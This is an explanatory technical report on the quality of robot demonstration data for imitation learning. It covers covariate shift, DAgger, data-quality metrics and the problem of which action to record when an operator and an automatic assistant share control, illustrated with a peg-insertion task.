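# Data quality of demonstrations produced by partly autonomous systems for imitation learning

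## Imitation learning and the ways a machine can share in collecting demonstrations

Imitation learning trains a machine to perform a task by copying recorded behaviour. Someone performs the task many times while a computer records the sensor readings and the performer's actions at each moment. A training program then fits a function from sensor readings to actions. Engineers have applied the method to cars, helicopters, robot arms and video games. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives the usual reason for choosing it, which is that showing a robot how to grasp something is simple, while writing a reward function that leads it to grasp properly can be hard.

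A demonstration is a recorded sequence of observations and actions. A policy is the function fitted to the demonstrations, now usually a neural network. It is called the learner while it is being trained. The operator is the person who controls or supervises the robot during recording.

In the simplest case, a human operator performs the whole demonstration. This report concerns cases where a machine performs part of it. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines robot autonomy as the capacity to perceive the environment and act towards objectives without direct outside guidance, especially from human operators. A partly autonomous system has some of that capacity and depends on a person for the rest. When such a system produces the demonstrations, the learner copies a mixture of human and machine behaviour, and it cannot tell them apart unless someone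 recorded which was which. "Collector" is the neutral word for whatever produced the behaviour, whether a person, a machine or both.

### A peg and a hole

The example used throughout is a task from *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (Sha, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which volunteers put a peg into a hole by remote control. The volunteer moves a small teacher arm by hand, and a larger robot arm follows it, taking a new command 15 times a second. The robot must pick up a peg 8 mm long and push it into a base, with less than a millimetre of clearance around it. The attempt succeeds only if the peg reaches the bottom, and fails if the robot drops the peg first or exceeds the arm's force limit.

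In Sha and colleagues' training format, an action is eight numbers: three for the fingertips' target position, four for their target orientation, and one for how far the gripper opens. An observation is a camera image plus eight numbers for where the hand is now. A 20-second attempt yields 300 pairs of observation and action.

### Behaviour cloning and its weak spot

The simplest way to learn from these pairs is behaviour cloning, which treats the problem as ordinary supervised prediction. Given $n$ demonstrations of $T$ steps each, the training program looks for the policy $\pi$ with the smallest average mismatch between its own action and the recorded one:

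$$\hat{L}(\pi)=\frac{1}{nT}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell\big(\pi(o_t^i),\,a_t^i\big)$$

Here $o_t^i$ and $a_t^i$ are the observation and the action at step $t$ of demonstration $i$, and $\ell$ is the penalty for a mismatch between the policy's action and the recorded one. In the textbook version, $\ell$ is 1 if the two actions differ and 0 if they agree. Real-valued robot commands almost never match exactly, so for robots $\ell$ is more often the squared distance between the two actions or the log loss. The log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the policy gives to the recorded action.

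A policy gets a low loss under this formula by matching the recorded actions, no matter who or what chose them or how good they were. The formula doesn't refer to the peg or the hole.

The formula also averages only over states that the collector visited. Suppose the operator always brings the peg down centred over the hole. The learner copies this well but not perfectly, and its peg arrives 2 mm to the left. No demonstration contains a camera image of a peg beside the hole. The policy still outputs an action, but it was never trained on such a state, so the action may well move the peg further off. This difference between the states in the training data and the states the learner reaches when it acts is called covariate shift.

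*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) describes two video games in which a cloned policy failed in situations missing from its demonstrations. In a kart-racing game, a policy cloned from a person's laps kept falling off the track. Extra laps did not help, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned policy would get stuck against an obstacle, a position the expert had never been in.

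### How fast the errors grow

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, had already put a bound on the damage. Let the cost of each step lie between 0 and 1, let $J$ be the expected total cost over $T$ steps, let $\pi^*$ be the expert, and let $\epsilon$ be the learner's chance of choosing a wrong action in a state drawn from the expert's own runs. Then

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\epsilon$$

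Until its first mistake, the learner stays among the expert's states, so the chance of any mistake during the attempt is at most $T\epsilon$. After a mistake, the worst case is a cost of 1 at every step, or $T$ in all. Multiplying the two gives the bound, $T^2\epsilon$. For the peg, suppose an attempt takes 300 steps and the error rate is one in a thousand. If the states never shifted, the learner would make 0.3 mistakes per attempt on average, but the bound allows for 90 bad steps out of 300. In some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of the length, so the gap is not only due to slack in the proof.

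The remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It goes as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on those demonstrations.
2. The learner runs the task itself, and the program stores every state it gets into, bad ones included.
3. For each of those states the expert supplies the action that he or she would have taken.
4. The program adds the new pairs to all the old ones, trains a fresh policy on the whole set and goes back to step 2.

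After enough rounds the training data cover the states that the learner actually reaches, and the guarantee becomes

$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\epsilon_N+O(1)$$

where $\epsilon_N$ is the error rate of the best policy on the states gathered over $N$ rounds, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If a slip costs five steps to put right and the error rate is again one in a thousand, the main term falls from 90 to 1.5.

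The strength of the guarantee depends on $u$. If a peg is nudged sideways, the expert can correct it in a few steps, but if it rolls off the table, the rest of the attempt is lost, so $u$ approaches $T$ and the guarantee is no better than the old one. In the kart game, the DAgger policy no longer fell off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each. Ross and colleagues also tried letting the expert make some of the decisions while the learner was driving, halving the expert's share every round. In the Mario game this did slightly better than leaving the learner alone (an average distance of 3,030 against 2,980), possibly because the expert occasionally got Mario unstuck and so added more varied situations to the data. Mixed control during collection has therefore been around for about as long as the standard remedy for covariate shift.

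Foster and colleagues later showed that the number of demonstrations behaviour cloning needs with the log loss grows only linearly with the length of the task if the expert is deterministic, the same policy acts at every time step, and the class of policies includes one that matches the expert. If the expert varies from one attempt to the next, as most people do when using a teacher arm, the number still grows quadratically in the worst case.

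The problem is worse for robots. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that with real-valued actions, the error in execution can exceed the error in training by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task, even when the physical system is stable and the expert is smooth and deterministic. In the proof, the learner faces one of two possible systems, each with its own expert, and has too little data to tell which. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other, so a learner that copies faithfully will destabilise one of them. In the paper's simulation of such a system, sending no commands outperformed every learned policy in the long run.

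That system was built to be hard, though, and Foster and colleagues found no dependence on length when they cloned a simulated walking robot, which also has continuous actions. The exponential result shows what can go wrong, but a laboratory training a robot to insert a peg can't use it to predict how badly its own policy will drift. Simchowitz and colleagues also identify remedies, one of which is action chunking, where the policy outputs several actions at a time and executes them all before the next observation. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) gives a worst case of $2^T$ for a policy that uses only the current state, and an upper bound of order $(k+1)^{T/k}$ for one that accurately predicts chunks of $k$ actions. With chunks of eight, the growth per step drops from a factor of 2 to about 1.3, which is still exponential but far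 slower.

The other solution is to change the data. Plain behaviour cloning keeps the error in check if the expert's trajectories are spread widely enough over the states and the expert's actions stabilise the system. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) uses the negative result to argue for changing how people collect demonstrations, since no change to the learning procedure alone removes the problem. How widely the trajectories spread depends on who is steering during recording.

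### Why laboratories bring in a machine

The first reason is operator time. Mirchandani, Belkhale and colleagues (2024) point out in *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?* that imitation learning needs expert operators, who practise beforehand, discard poor demonstrations and often reset the scene after each attempt. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI* that equipment, energy and breakages add to the cost.

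Some tasks also require too much precision for direct control. Sha and colleagues attribute this to the operator's limited view, the delay between hand and robot, and the mismatch between human and mechanical arms. Even when people can easily decide what should happen next, they have trouble holding a peg to within a millimetre through a teacher arm.

### Five arrangements

Engineers were dividing control between people and robots long before they wanted training data. *Shared Control/Autonomy*, a review of 195 recent papers by Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, traces the term "shared control" to the early 1970s and work on space robots at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. It sorts the methods into 21 families, including input blending (32 papers) and traded control, where person and machine take turns (12 papers). For demonstrations, a coarser division based on who decides each action is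 enough.

In unaided remote control the operator decides all of them, and the robot only follows.

In blended control the operator and an automatic controller, the assistant, both contribute to the action at the same moment. Sha and colleagues write their version as

$$a_t=a_t^h\oplus\alpha\,a_t^{\mathrm{res}}$$

where $a_t^h$ is the human command, $a_t^{\mathrm{res}}$ is the assistant's correction, $\alpha$ sets how large a correction can be, and $\oplus$ adds the shifts in position and grip and composes the rotations. The correction has seven numbers, because three are enough for a small rotation. The assistant receives the human command as one of its inputs, so it corrects what the operator is doing at that moment and does not follow a plan of its own.

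Control with a safety filter looks similar in a diagram but has a different purpose. The filter automatically blocks or replaces commands that a rule or model marks as dangerous and passes all others through unchanged. It does not help with the task itself, such as inserting a peg into a hole.

In an autonomous policy with interventions, the policy controls the machine while an operator watches. When something goes wrong, the operator takes over for a while and then hands control back. Laboratories then train on these takeovers. The scheme is related to DAgger, in which the expert only labels states while the learner stays in control, but an operator who intervenes also changes which states come next.

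An autonomous rollout is one recorded attempt by a policy acting without an operator. In the method that Mirchandani and colleagues describe, people first record ordinary demonstrations. A policy trains on them and then makes many attempts, and a success detector selects which attempts to add to the training data. The detector can be a learned model, a hand-written rule or a person, and it classifies each attempt as a success or failure based on the final state. The peg simulator of Sha and colleagues uses a rule that the peg must come within 2.5 mm of a preset position. A machine or a person must also reset the scene between attempts.

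The difference is easiest to see in the logs. In a hypothetical attempt of 300 steps, the peg is 2 mm left of the hole's centre and 5 mm above the rim at step 240. The person or policy in control then commands a hurried move of 3 mm right and 6 mm down, which would put the peg 1 mm right of centre, far enough to miss the hole.

| Arrangement | Who decides | The log at step 240 | The rest of the log |
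|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided remote control | Operator | Command and executed action agree: 3 mm right, 6 mm down | The peg hits the rim; the operator backs off, searches and gets it in |
| Blended control | Operator and assistant together | Command: 3 mm right, 6 mm down. Correction: 1 mm left. Executed: 2 mm right, 6 mm down | The peg enters the hole at once, with no search |
| Control with a safety filter | Operator, except where the filter acts | Command: 3 mm right, 6 mm down. Executed: 3 mm right, 2 mm down | The peg stops above the rim, still a millimetre off; the operator corrects by hand |
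| Autonomous policy with interventions | Policy, then operator, then policy | Policy's action: 3 mm right, 6 mm down | The peg hits the rim; the operator drives from step 241 to step 270, and the policy finishes |
| Autonomous rollouts with a success detector | Policy throughout | Policy's action: 3 mm right, 6 mm down | The peg jams and the detector returns "no", so the attempt never reaches the learner; a later attempt that goes in cleanly does |

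All five logs start from the same slip, but a learner would learn quite different things about it from them. The unaided log contains a human recovery from a jam. The blended log contains no jam, and its command differs from its executed action, so somebody has to choose which of the two the learner will copy. The rollout data does not include the slip.

Real systems don't fit the table's categories so neatly. Sha and colleagues limit how far the joints may move in one step in both the assisted and direct modes, so even their unaided demonstrations involved a little machine control. Their blended mode, in turn, comes close to autonomy in places. Sha and colleagues told volunteers in the instruction sheet that the assistant would complete the insertion once the robot came near the hole. The log of such an attempt therefore contains mostly human control while the arm crosses the table and mostly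 machine control during the insertion, where the tolerance is tightest.

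## What makes a set of demonstrations good for training

*Data Quality in Imitation Learning* (Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh, 2023) defines data quality in terms of covariate shift. Under this definition, good data keep the trained policy among the states that the collector visited. Roboticists have usually judged a set of demonstrations by the operator's skill or by how many different states the recordings cover, but Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh considered both measures too loose.

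### The definition

Let $\rho_c$ be the distribution of states the collector visits, averaged over the steps of an attempt, and let $\rho_\pi$ be the same for the trained policy. If an algorithm $A$ turns the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ into a policy $\pi$, the quality of the dataset is

$$Q(\mathcal{D};\pi_c,A)=-D(\rho_\pi,\rho_c),\qquad \pi=A(\mathcal{D})$$

where $\pi_c$ is the collector's own policy and $D$ is a divergence, a number that is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. The theorem below uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log(\rho_\pi(s)/\rho_c(s))$ over the states the trained policy visits. The highest possible quality is 0, and a dataset reaches it only if the trained policy visits the same states as the collector, equally often.

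Because the definition includes $A$, the quality of a dataset depends on $A$. Robomimic, a public collection of simulated robot tasks with human demonstrations, provides a rough illustration. In its Square task, the robot fits a square nut over a peg, and two inexperienced operators recorded 100 demonstrations. Policies that Belkhale and colleagues trained on those 100 succeeded 2% of the time. In *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained a network with a memory of earlier steps on the same 100, and it completed the task within 25 seconds 35% of the time. The two teams' procedures differed in several ways, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

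### Action divergence

The definition is about states, while a training program can only adjust actions. Belkhale and colleagues connect the two through action divergence, which is how far the learner's action distribution lies from the collector's in the same state. Let $\delta_t$ be the KL action divergence at step $t$, averaged over the states the learner reaches at that step. Their Theorem 4.1 then gives, for an attempt of $T$ steps,

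$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho_\pi,\rho_c)\le\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(T-t)\,\delta_t$$

The proof bounds the gap between the learner's and the collector's state distributions at each step. Both start from the same initial states, so the gap is zero at first. The physics is the same for both, so each step can widen the gap by at most that step's action divergence. The amount added at step $t$ stays in the bound for all $T-t$ later states, and averaging over the attempt gives the weights.

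Suppose the divergence is 0.001 at every step. The weights $T, T-1, \dots, 1$ add up to $T(T+1)/2$, so the bound is $0.001\,(T+1)/2$, which is 0.0505 for an attempt of 100 steps and 0.0255 for one of 50. Pinsker's inequality implies that the shares of time the learner and collector spend in any chosen group of states differ by at most $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$. That limit is 16 percentage points for 100 steps and 11 for 50.

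Shorter demonstrations therefore help, as long as hurrying doesn't make the operator less consistent. The weights also make early mistakes count for more. In a 300-step peg insertion, a divergence at step 240 counts a fifth as much as the same divergence at the start, since only 60 steps remain. The theorem measures drift from the collector's states rather than task failure, so it gives a low weight to errors at step 240 even though a millimetre there decides whether the peg goes in.

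The theorem's bound also has limits. It averages the divergence over the states the learner visits, but training reduces the mismatch only on the states the collector visited. Nothing caps the divergence on states that only the learner visits. If the learner sometimes takes an action that the collector never takes, the KL divergence is infinite and the theorem gives no bound. The theorem is more useful for deciding which errors to reduce than for predicting how far a policy will drift.

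The collector can also reduce action divergence. If an operator acts differently each time the robot passes through a state, and the data contain only a few such passes, even a flexible network will have trouble learning the pattern. Belkhale and colleagues therefore recommend collecting more consistent actions. An easy way to get them is to select for smooth motion. Kulkarni, Dhar and Cui (2026), in *Learning from the Best*, report 16% higher success on robomimic tasks with a sixth of the data.

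Consistency is hard to measure. On the Square task, the inexperienced operators' actions varied slightly less among nearby states than the experienced operators' did (0.061 against 0.062), even though the inexperienced operators' data produced far worse policies. Belkhale and colleagues noticed that the inexperienced operators picked up the nut by different parts, and they suspect that a measure based on a single time step misses such differences in strategy.

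### Transition diversity

The other property in their account is transition diversity, the variety of next states that can follow the same state and action. A peg may settle a little differently in the gripper each time, even if the operator repeats the movement exactly. This variation comes from the environment, so it takes the collector into new states without corrupting the recorded actions.

Belkhale and colleagues compared two kinds of noise using a scripted controller that steers a point around an obstacle to a target. They added random noise either to the point's motion or to the controller's actions, matching the amounts so that both datasets covered equally varied states. With ten demonstrations at the largest noise level and almost no noise during testing, the policy succeeded in 100% of attempts when the noise had been in the motion and 88% when it had been in the actions. A few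 noisy examples are not enough for a learner to work out what the controller would have done without the noise. When the training data had both kinds of noise, success rose back to at least 95%.

More noise in the motion is not always better, though. On Square, with 200 demonstrations and a fixed, moderate amount of noise during testing, success went from 27% to 57% to 82% as the training noise rose to the same level as in the test, then fell to 54% and 48% as it rose further. A formula in the paper suggests why. Suppose the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ state variables, the data contain $N$ recorded transitions from a given state, and the learner copies the collector perfectly there. The chance that its next state falls within $\epsilon$ of a recorded one, in every variable, is

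$$P=1-\left(1-\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\tfrac{\epsilon}{2\sigma}\right)^{d}\right)^{N}$$

where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 to 1 as its argument grows. With eight variables, 200 recorded transitions and $\epsilon=\sigma$, the chance is 66%. If the noise doubles while $\epsilon$ stays put, the chance drops below 1%. The demonstrations now cover more ground, but so thinly that a new state rarely has a recorded neighbour.

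### Skill, success and variety

The same operator can produce good or bad data depending on the equipment. In *How to Train Your Robots?*, Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025) had one person record 100 demonstrations per task in each of three ways: guiding the arm by hand, moving a virtual-reality controller, and using a spacemouse, a small joystick-like device. They trained the same type of policy throughout, because data quality depends on the learner. Hand guidance gave the most consistent actions and the best policies for opening a drawer and turning over a glass, but it did worse than the other two methods for pressing a sanitiser pump. The robot has to replay a hand-guided motion to recover the commands, and the correction for the force of pressing made those commands jerky. Li and colleagues describe the interface as a modifier between the person's intention and the recorded action, a description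 that also fits an automatic assistant.

An operator's expert knowledge can even make the data worse. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), by the Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, describes a task in which a block lies outside the robot's initial view and the robot must take it with the nearer hand. Operators who already knew where the block was reached straight for it. Policies trained on their demonstrations chose the correct hand in 50% or 53% of 30 trials, depending on the operator's viewpoint, which is no better than chance. When the operators first made the robot lean over and look, the policy chose correctly every time. The quick demonstrations were more skilful, but the recordings did not contain the reason for choosing one hand over the other, and neither would more recordings of the same kind.

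A successful demonstration can still be poor training data. In another of the Maniformer team's experiments, some demonstrations took needless detours. The trained policies kept about 90% of the extra path length, and when 80% of the data contained detours, execution slowed by 29%. *Diversity You Can Actually Measure* (2026) covers only datasets in which every demonstration succeeds, and still treats a policy's performance as closely tied to the dataset's composition.

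*Should We Learn Contact-Rich Manipulation Policies from Sampling-Based Planners?* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) compared two automatic planners on a task in which two simulated arms turn a large cylinder through 180 degrees. One planner grows a tree of movements towards randomly chosen intermediate positions, so it wanders and sometimes moves the cylinder away from the goal. The other heads for the goal and changes its grip only when a joint reaches its limit. The wandering planner covered slightly more states, but policies trained on 100 of its demonstrations succeeded only 44% of the time, against 99% for the direct planner. With 5,000 demonstrations from the wandering planner, the success rate was still only 84%.

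### What a weaker operator's demonstration is worth

Guo and colleagues measured such differences with a data multiple, which is how many times as many demonstrations one group needs as another for its policies to reach the same success rate. They trained some policies on 12 to 100 demonstrations of the Square task from robomimic's two experienced operators, and others on the same numbers from its two inexperienced operators. They plotted the log-odds of success against the logarithm of the number of demonstrations and fitted parallel lines, one for each group. The horizontal distance between the lines is the logarithm of the multiple.

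When policies had robomimic's usual limit of 25 seconds, it took 1.55 times as many demonstrations from the inexperienced operators to match those from the experienced pair, or about 62 to match 40. With a limit of 100 seconds, the multiple fell to 1.11. The inexperienced operators had taken nearly twice as long over each demonstration, and the policies had copied their pace. With 100 demonstrations, the longer limit raised the success rate of these policies from 35% to 52%, but that of the experienced pair's policies only from 55% to 57%.

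Much of what looked like poor data on Square was thus the result of policies accurately copying slow behaviour and running out of time. This was less true on Can, where the robot moves a can from one bin to another and the multiple fell only from 1.88 to 1.61. Both tasks are simulated and there were only four operators, so a laboratory can't use these figures to predict how useful its own operators' demonstrations will be.

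Mixing demonstrations from the experienced and inexperienced operators made them less useful than they were separately. If each demonstration were as useful in a mixed set as in a set from its own group, a half-and-half set on Square would need $1/(0.5+0.5/1.55)=1.22$ times as many demonstrations as a set from the experienced pair. It needed 13% more than that, and the excess stayed about the same at every time limit from 20 to 200 seconds. At 100 seconds and 100 demonstrations, the mixed set did worse than the inexperienced operators' data alone (47% against 52%). Mixing also hurt within the experienced pair, where 40 demonstrations from one of the operators gave better policies than 40 drawn from both.

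Guo and colleagues think differences in speed are a plausible cause, since two operators who move at different rates give the learner conflicting actions for the same observation. But mixing doesn't always hurt. Li and colleagues combined hand-guided and virtual-reality demonstrations and got success rates 20% higher on average than with either kind alone, though they ran only 20 trials per policy. Their training data came from a single person, so it may have contained fewer conflicting habits. Neither study covers demonstrations in which a person and a machine share control, which are also a kind of mixture.

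### How much variety helps

Consistent actions reduce action divergence, but if the collector always takes exactly the same path, the demonstrations don't show the learner what to do when it strays from that path. In *Geometric Entropy*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for a balance between consistency and variety by measuring how much the shape of the robot's path varies across demonstrations.

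Their measure uses only the stretches in which the gripper moves freely, before it grasps or places something. A program resamples each stretch to 50 points, shifts and rotates it so that all stretches end at the same target, and scales away its length. Each path becomes a list of 150 numbers. The program then finds the independent directions in which these lists vary, with variances $\lambda_j$, and computes

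$$H_G=\ln d_{\mathrm{eff}}+\ln\sum_j\lambda_j,\qquad d_{\mathrm{eff}}=\exp\Big(-\sum_j p_j\ln p_j\Big),\qquad p_j=\frac{\lambda_j}{\sum_k\lambda_k}$$

Here $d_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is the effective number of independent ways in which the paths differ. It equals 1 if all the variation lies in one direction and 2 if it is split equally between two directions. The sum of the variances measures how far apart the paths are.

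Luo and colleagues varied entropy by making a simulated arm approach its target through a point on a circle above it. In a cube-stacking task, near-straight descents had an entropy of 2.90. With the widest circle, entropy was 3.67 when each demonstration could approach from any angle, but only 3.00 when all of them used the same angle, because a long detour adds little entropy if every demonstration takes it.

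Success tended to rise and then fall as entropy increased. Policies at first became better at handling unfamiliar starting positions, but beyond a certain point they began to confuse approaches or blend them into movements that didn't work. The best entropy was lower when there were more demonstrations. On a peg-insertion task, which the policies learned more easily, success fell more sharply after the peak. For $\pi_{0.5}$, a model already trained on a large amount of robot data, more variety in the new demonstrations only lowered success. On a real arm, success at cube stacking peaked at an entropy of about 3.3, while success at opening a drawer and at putting a toy in a basket declined throughout.

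Luo and colleagues explain the pattern by "task mastery": the better a learner already is at a task, the less variety it needs and tolerates. This explanation fits their results, but it would also fit almost any curve, since they can interpret a plain decline as a sign of high mastery. They suggest estimating mastery from a policy's success after training on low-variety data. A much stricter test would be to use that estimate to predict the peak for a new task. Geometric entropy also ignores speed and everything that happens in contact, so it would hardly capture the assistant's contribution in the peg task of Sha and colleagues, where the assistant acts mostly during the insertion.

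### Learnable and worth copying

Under Belkhale and colleagues' definition, demonstrations can have a quality of 0, the best possible score, even if the robot never moves the peg it is supposed to handle. If an operator leaves the arm parked for all 300 steps of every attempt, the actions never vary, the learner copies them perfectly, and the trained policy visits exactly the same states as the operator.

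A collector that uses dangerous force can score as well as a gentle one. Maniformer compared two control modes for opening a door. In a representative recording, the contact force peaked at 120.5 newtons with stiff position control and at 34.6 newtons with compliant control, which lets the arm give way. A policy that perfectly reproduced the stiff recordings, including their force, would score no lower than one that reproduced the compliant ones.

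Belkhale and colleagues weren't trying to rule this out. They call the collector an expert throughout, and their scripted controller for the obstacle task succeeded in at least 96% of attempts, so staying close to it usually meant doing the task well. *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (2026) notes that recent systems built on large demonstration sets likewise "assume the demonstrations are worth imitating". That assumption is reasonable when a trained person performs every step with care, but someone needs to check it when a machine has chosen some of the actions.

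It helps to keep two properties apart. Data are learnable if a given algorithm, with the amount of data available, reproduces the collector's behaviour closely. Behaviour is worth copying if its owner would be content to see the robot repeat it exactly. Let each state carry a cost between 0 and 1, covering whatever matters (failure, excessive force, danger to a bystander), and let $C$ be the average cost over the states a policy visits. Pinsker's inequality then gives

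$$C(\pi)\le C(\pi_c)+\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho_\pi,\rho_c)}$$

The collector's cost, $C(\pi_c)$, indicates whether the behaviour is worth copying, while the square-root term depends on how learnable the data are. In the 100-step example, this term is at most 0.16. More consistent demonstrations of the same behaviour can shrink it but don't change $C(\pi_c)$. Ross and Bagnell's bound also adds an error term to the expert's cost.

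The detour experiment shows how the definition of data quality can conflict with what a robot's owner wants. The policies kept most of the extra path length but only 45% of the extra jerk. Under the definition, any jerk that changes the visited states and fails to carry over to the policy counts against the data, even though the owner would be glad to lose it. A policy that went straight to the target would be even better for the owner but would score worse.

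Learnability and whether behaviour is worth copying also require different checks. Learnability depends on the learner, so the direct test is to train a policy and measure how far it strays from the collector. Whether behaviour is worth copying can be determined before training, but this requires information that a log of camera images and commands may not contain, such as contact forces or a bystander's position. Low action variance and low geometric entropy are not evidence that behaviour is worth copying. If an assistant steadied the operator in the stiff door-opening task without reducing the force, the data would become easier to learn from, and the policy would push at 120 newtons more reliably.

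## Which action gets recorded when a person and a machine steer together

Behaviour cloning needs one action for each observation, but blended control produces three at every step: the operator's command, the assistant's proposal, and the executed action, which combines the two. Which one the learner should copy depends on how the system mixes the commands and on whether the assistant will still be running when the trained policy is deployed.

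### Two ways to mix commands

One formula is a weighted average,

$$a_t=(1-w_t)\,a_t^h+w_t\,a_t^r$$

where $a_t^h$ is the operator's command, $a_t^r$ is the action the assistant would take on its own, and $w_t$, between 0 and 1, is the assistant's share. Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, called this the de facto standard among path-planning researchers who work on shared control.

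Much of the research concerns how to divide control between the person and the machine. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, concluded from a user study that the division should depend on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user. Zeestraten, Havoutis and Calinon (2018), in *Programming by Demonstration for Shared Control with an Application in Teleoperation*, represent each party's desired position as a bell curve and multiply the two, which gives more weight to the narrower curve. Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BlenDAgger*, blend commands while an operator corrects a running policy, so the policy itself is the assistant. The policy's share grows when the two commands point the same way and the current observation resembles the training data, and shrinks when the operator pushes harder.

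The other formula, from the peg task, is $a_t=a_t^h\oplus\alpha\,a_t^{\mathrm{res}}$, which adds a scaled correction to the operator's command. *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* (Schaff and Walter, 2020) uses a plain sum of the same kind.

The average can also be written as $a_t^h+w_t(a_t^r-a_t^h)$, a command plus a correction, so it resembles the sum. But it requires more of the assistant. For a sum, the assistant only needs to improve on a command that somebody else supplies, while for an average it needs a complete action of its own, so it must already be able to do the task to some extent. Sha and colleagues object that once a laboratory has a competent autonomous policy, remote control is often no longer the bottleneck.

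### A policy that neither party has

In both cases the recorded behaviour comes from a joint policy. Let $\pi_h$ be the operator, who acts on the state $s$ and a goal $g$, let $\pi_r$ be the assistant, which may also receive the operator's command, and let $m$ be the mixing formula. Then the executed action has the distribution

$$\pi_J(a\mid s,g)=\iint \pi_h(a^h\mid s,g)\,\pi_r(a^r\mid s,a^h)\,\delta\big(a-m(a^h,a^r)\big)\,da^h\,da^r$$

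where $\delta$ keeps only the pairs of commands that mix to $a$. In the terms of Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh's definition of data quality, $\pi_J$ is the collector.

Suppose the peg is 2 mm left of the hole. The operator commands 3 mm to the right, the assistant commands 1 mm to the right, and the robot moves by the average, 2 mm. The peg is centred, although either command alone would have missed by 1 mm. Averaging can also make things worse. If a pedestrian stands in front of a powered wheelchair, the driver may steer left while the assistant steers right, and the average goes straight ahead. Trautman points out that a weighted average of two safe trajectories can be unsafe, and *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020) warns that a blended action may be worse than following either policy.

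The mix of human and machine control also varies along the route. In *Adaptive Shared Control with Human Intention Estimation for Human Agent Collaboration*, Amirshirzad, Ugur and colleagues had an operator steer a simulated mobile robot around obstacles with an assistant whose share of control depended on how confidently it could predict the operator's route. The operator's share rose at the start and between the obstacles, where several of the demonstrated routes were still possible. The commands logged from such a system therefore come mostly from the human where the route forks and more from the assistant between forks.

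Deleting the assistant's part also can't recover an unaided demonstration. Sha and colleagues list as a limitation that people may change how they operate when an assistant is present. An operator who notices that the peg always slides into line may stop aiming carefully, and the logged commands will reflect the less careful aiming.

### Three labels for one overshoot

This example uses the additive formula and an operator who always overshoots by 1 mm. The peg is 2 mm left of the hole, the operator commands 3 mm right, and the assistant subtracts 1 mm, the largest correction it can make. A learner that copies its label perfectly then does the following.

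| Label | Learner's action | Peg without the assistant | Peg with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's command | 3 mm right | 1 mm right of centre | Centred |
| Executed action | 2 mm right | Centred | Centred if the assistant checks the command first; 1 mm left if it always subtracts 1 mm |
| Assistant's correction | 1 mm left | 3 mm left of centre | 2 mm left at best |

Operator commands are therefore the right label for a learner that will replace the operator and keep the assistant, while executed actions are the right label for one that will work alone. The assistant's correction is useless as an action. It is a sensible label only if the learner also receives the operator's command as an input, and that learner becomes a second copy of the assistant. Under a weighted average, the assistant's proposal is a complete action, so a learner can carry it out, but the learner also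 copies the assistant's mistakes. In the earlier example, it would stop 1 mm short of the hole, and averaging its proposal with the original assistant's wouldn't help because both would stop at the same point.

Operator labels also create a problem for a learner that works alone. The log contains states that the operator and machine reached together, but the labels contain only the operator's actions. Even if the learner copies the labels perfectly, its actions will still differ somewhat from those of the pair that collected the data, and neither more data nor a larger network will remove the difference.

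Smith and colleagues compared the two kinds of label on a simulated coffee-making task in which the robot always executed the blended action. They trained one version of the learner on the blended actions and another on the operator's part, then tested both without the operator. Over three rounds of corrections, success rates were 8%, 15% and 27% with blended labels and 0%, 5% and 23% with operator labels. Blended labels did better in every round, as the table predicts, but the evidence is weak. The study covered one task, each success rate comes from 100 test attempts, and the final gap of four points equals one standard deviation across training seeds.

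The result is also a little surprising, because the assistant in their system is an earlier version of the learner. A blended label differs from what the policy already does by $(1-w)(a^h-a^r)$, which is only half the operator's correction when the shares are equal. Operator labels did not teach faster, even though they record the full correction. This is some evidence that, at least on this task, it matters more that labels match the motion in the log than that they record the full correction.

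In simulation, Sha and colleagues trained a policy on 2,000 successful attempts made with their assistant, as a near-expert stand-in for a human operator. They then ran the policy with and without the assistant. On the peg task, its progress score was 0.99 out of 1 without the assistant and 0.93 with it. On a harder task, screwing a nut onto a bolt, the assistant raised its score from 0.61 to 0.74. So applying the assistant a second time did slight harm where the policy was already accurate and helped where it wasn't.

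"Executed action" also needs a definition when the robot touches something, because the arm's target and actual positions can then differ. Sha and colleagues' arm yields under contact as if a spring connected it to its target position. At rest, the contact force is the spring's stiffness times the distance between the two positions. If the stiffness is 1 newton per millimetre and the target lies 4 mm below a peg resting on the rim, the arm presses down with 4 newtons. A learner that copies the final target will also press, while one that copies the positions the arm reached will hold the peg against the rim without pushing.

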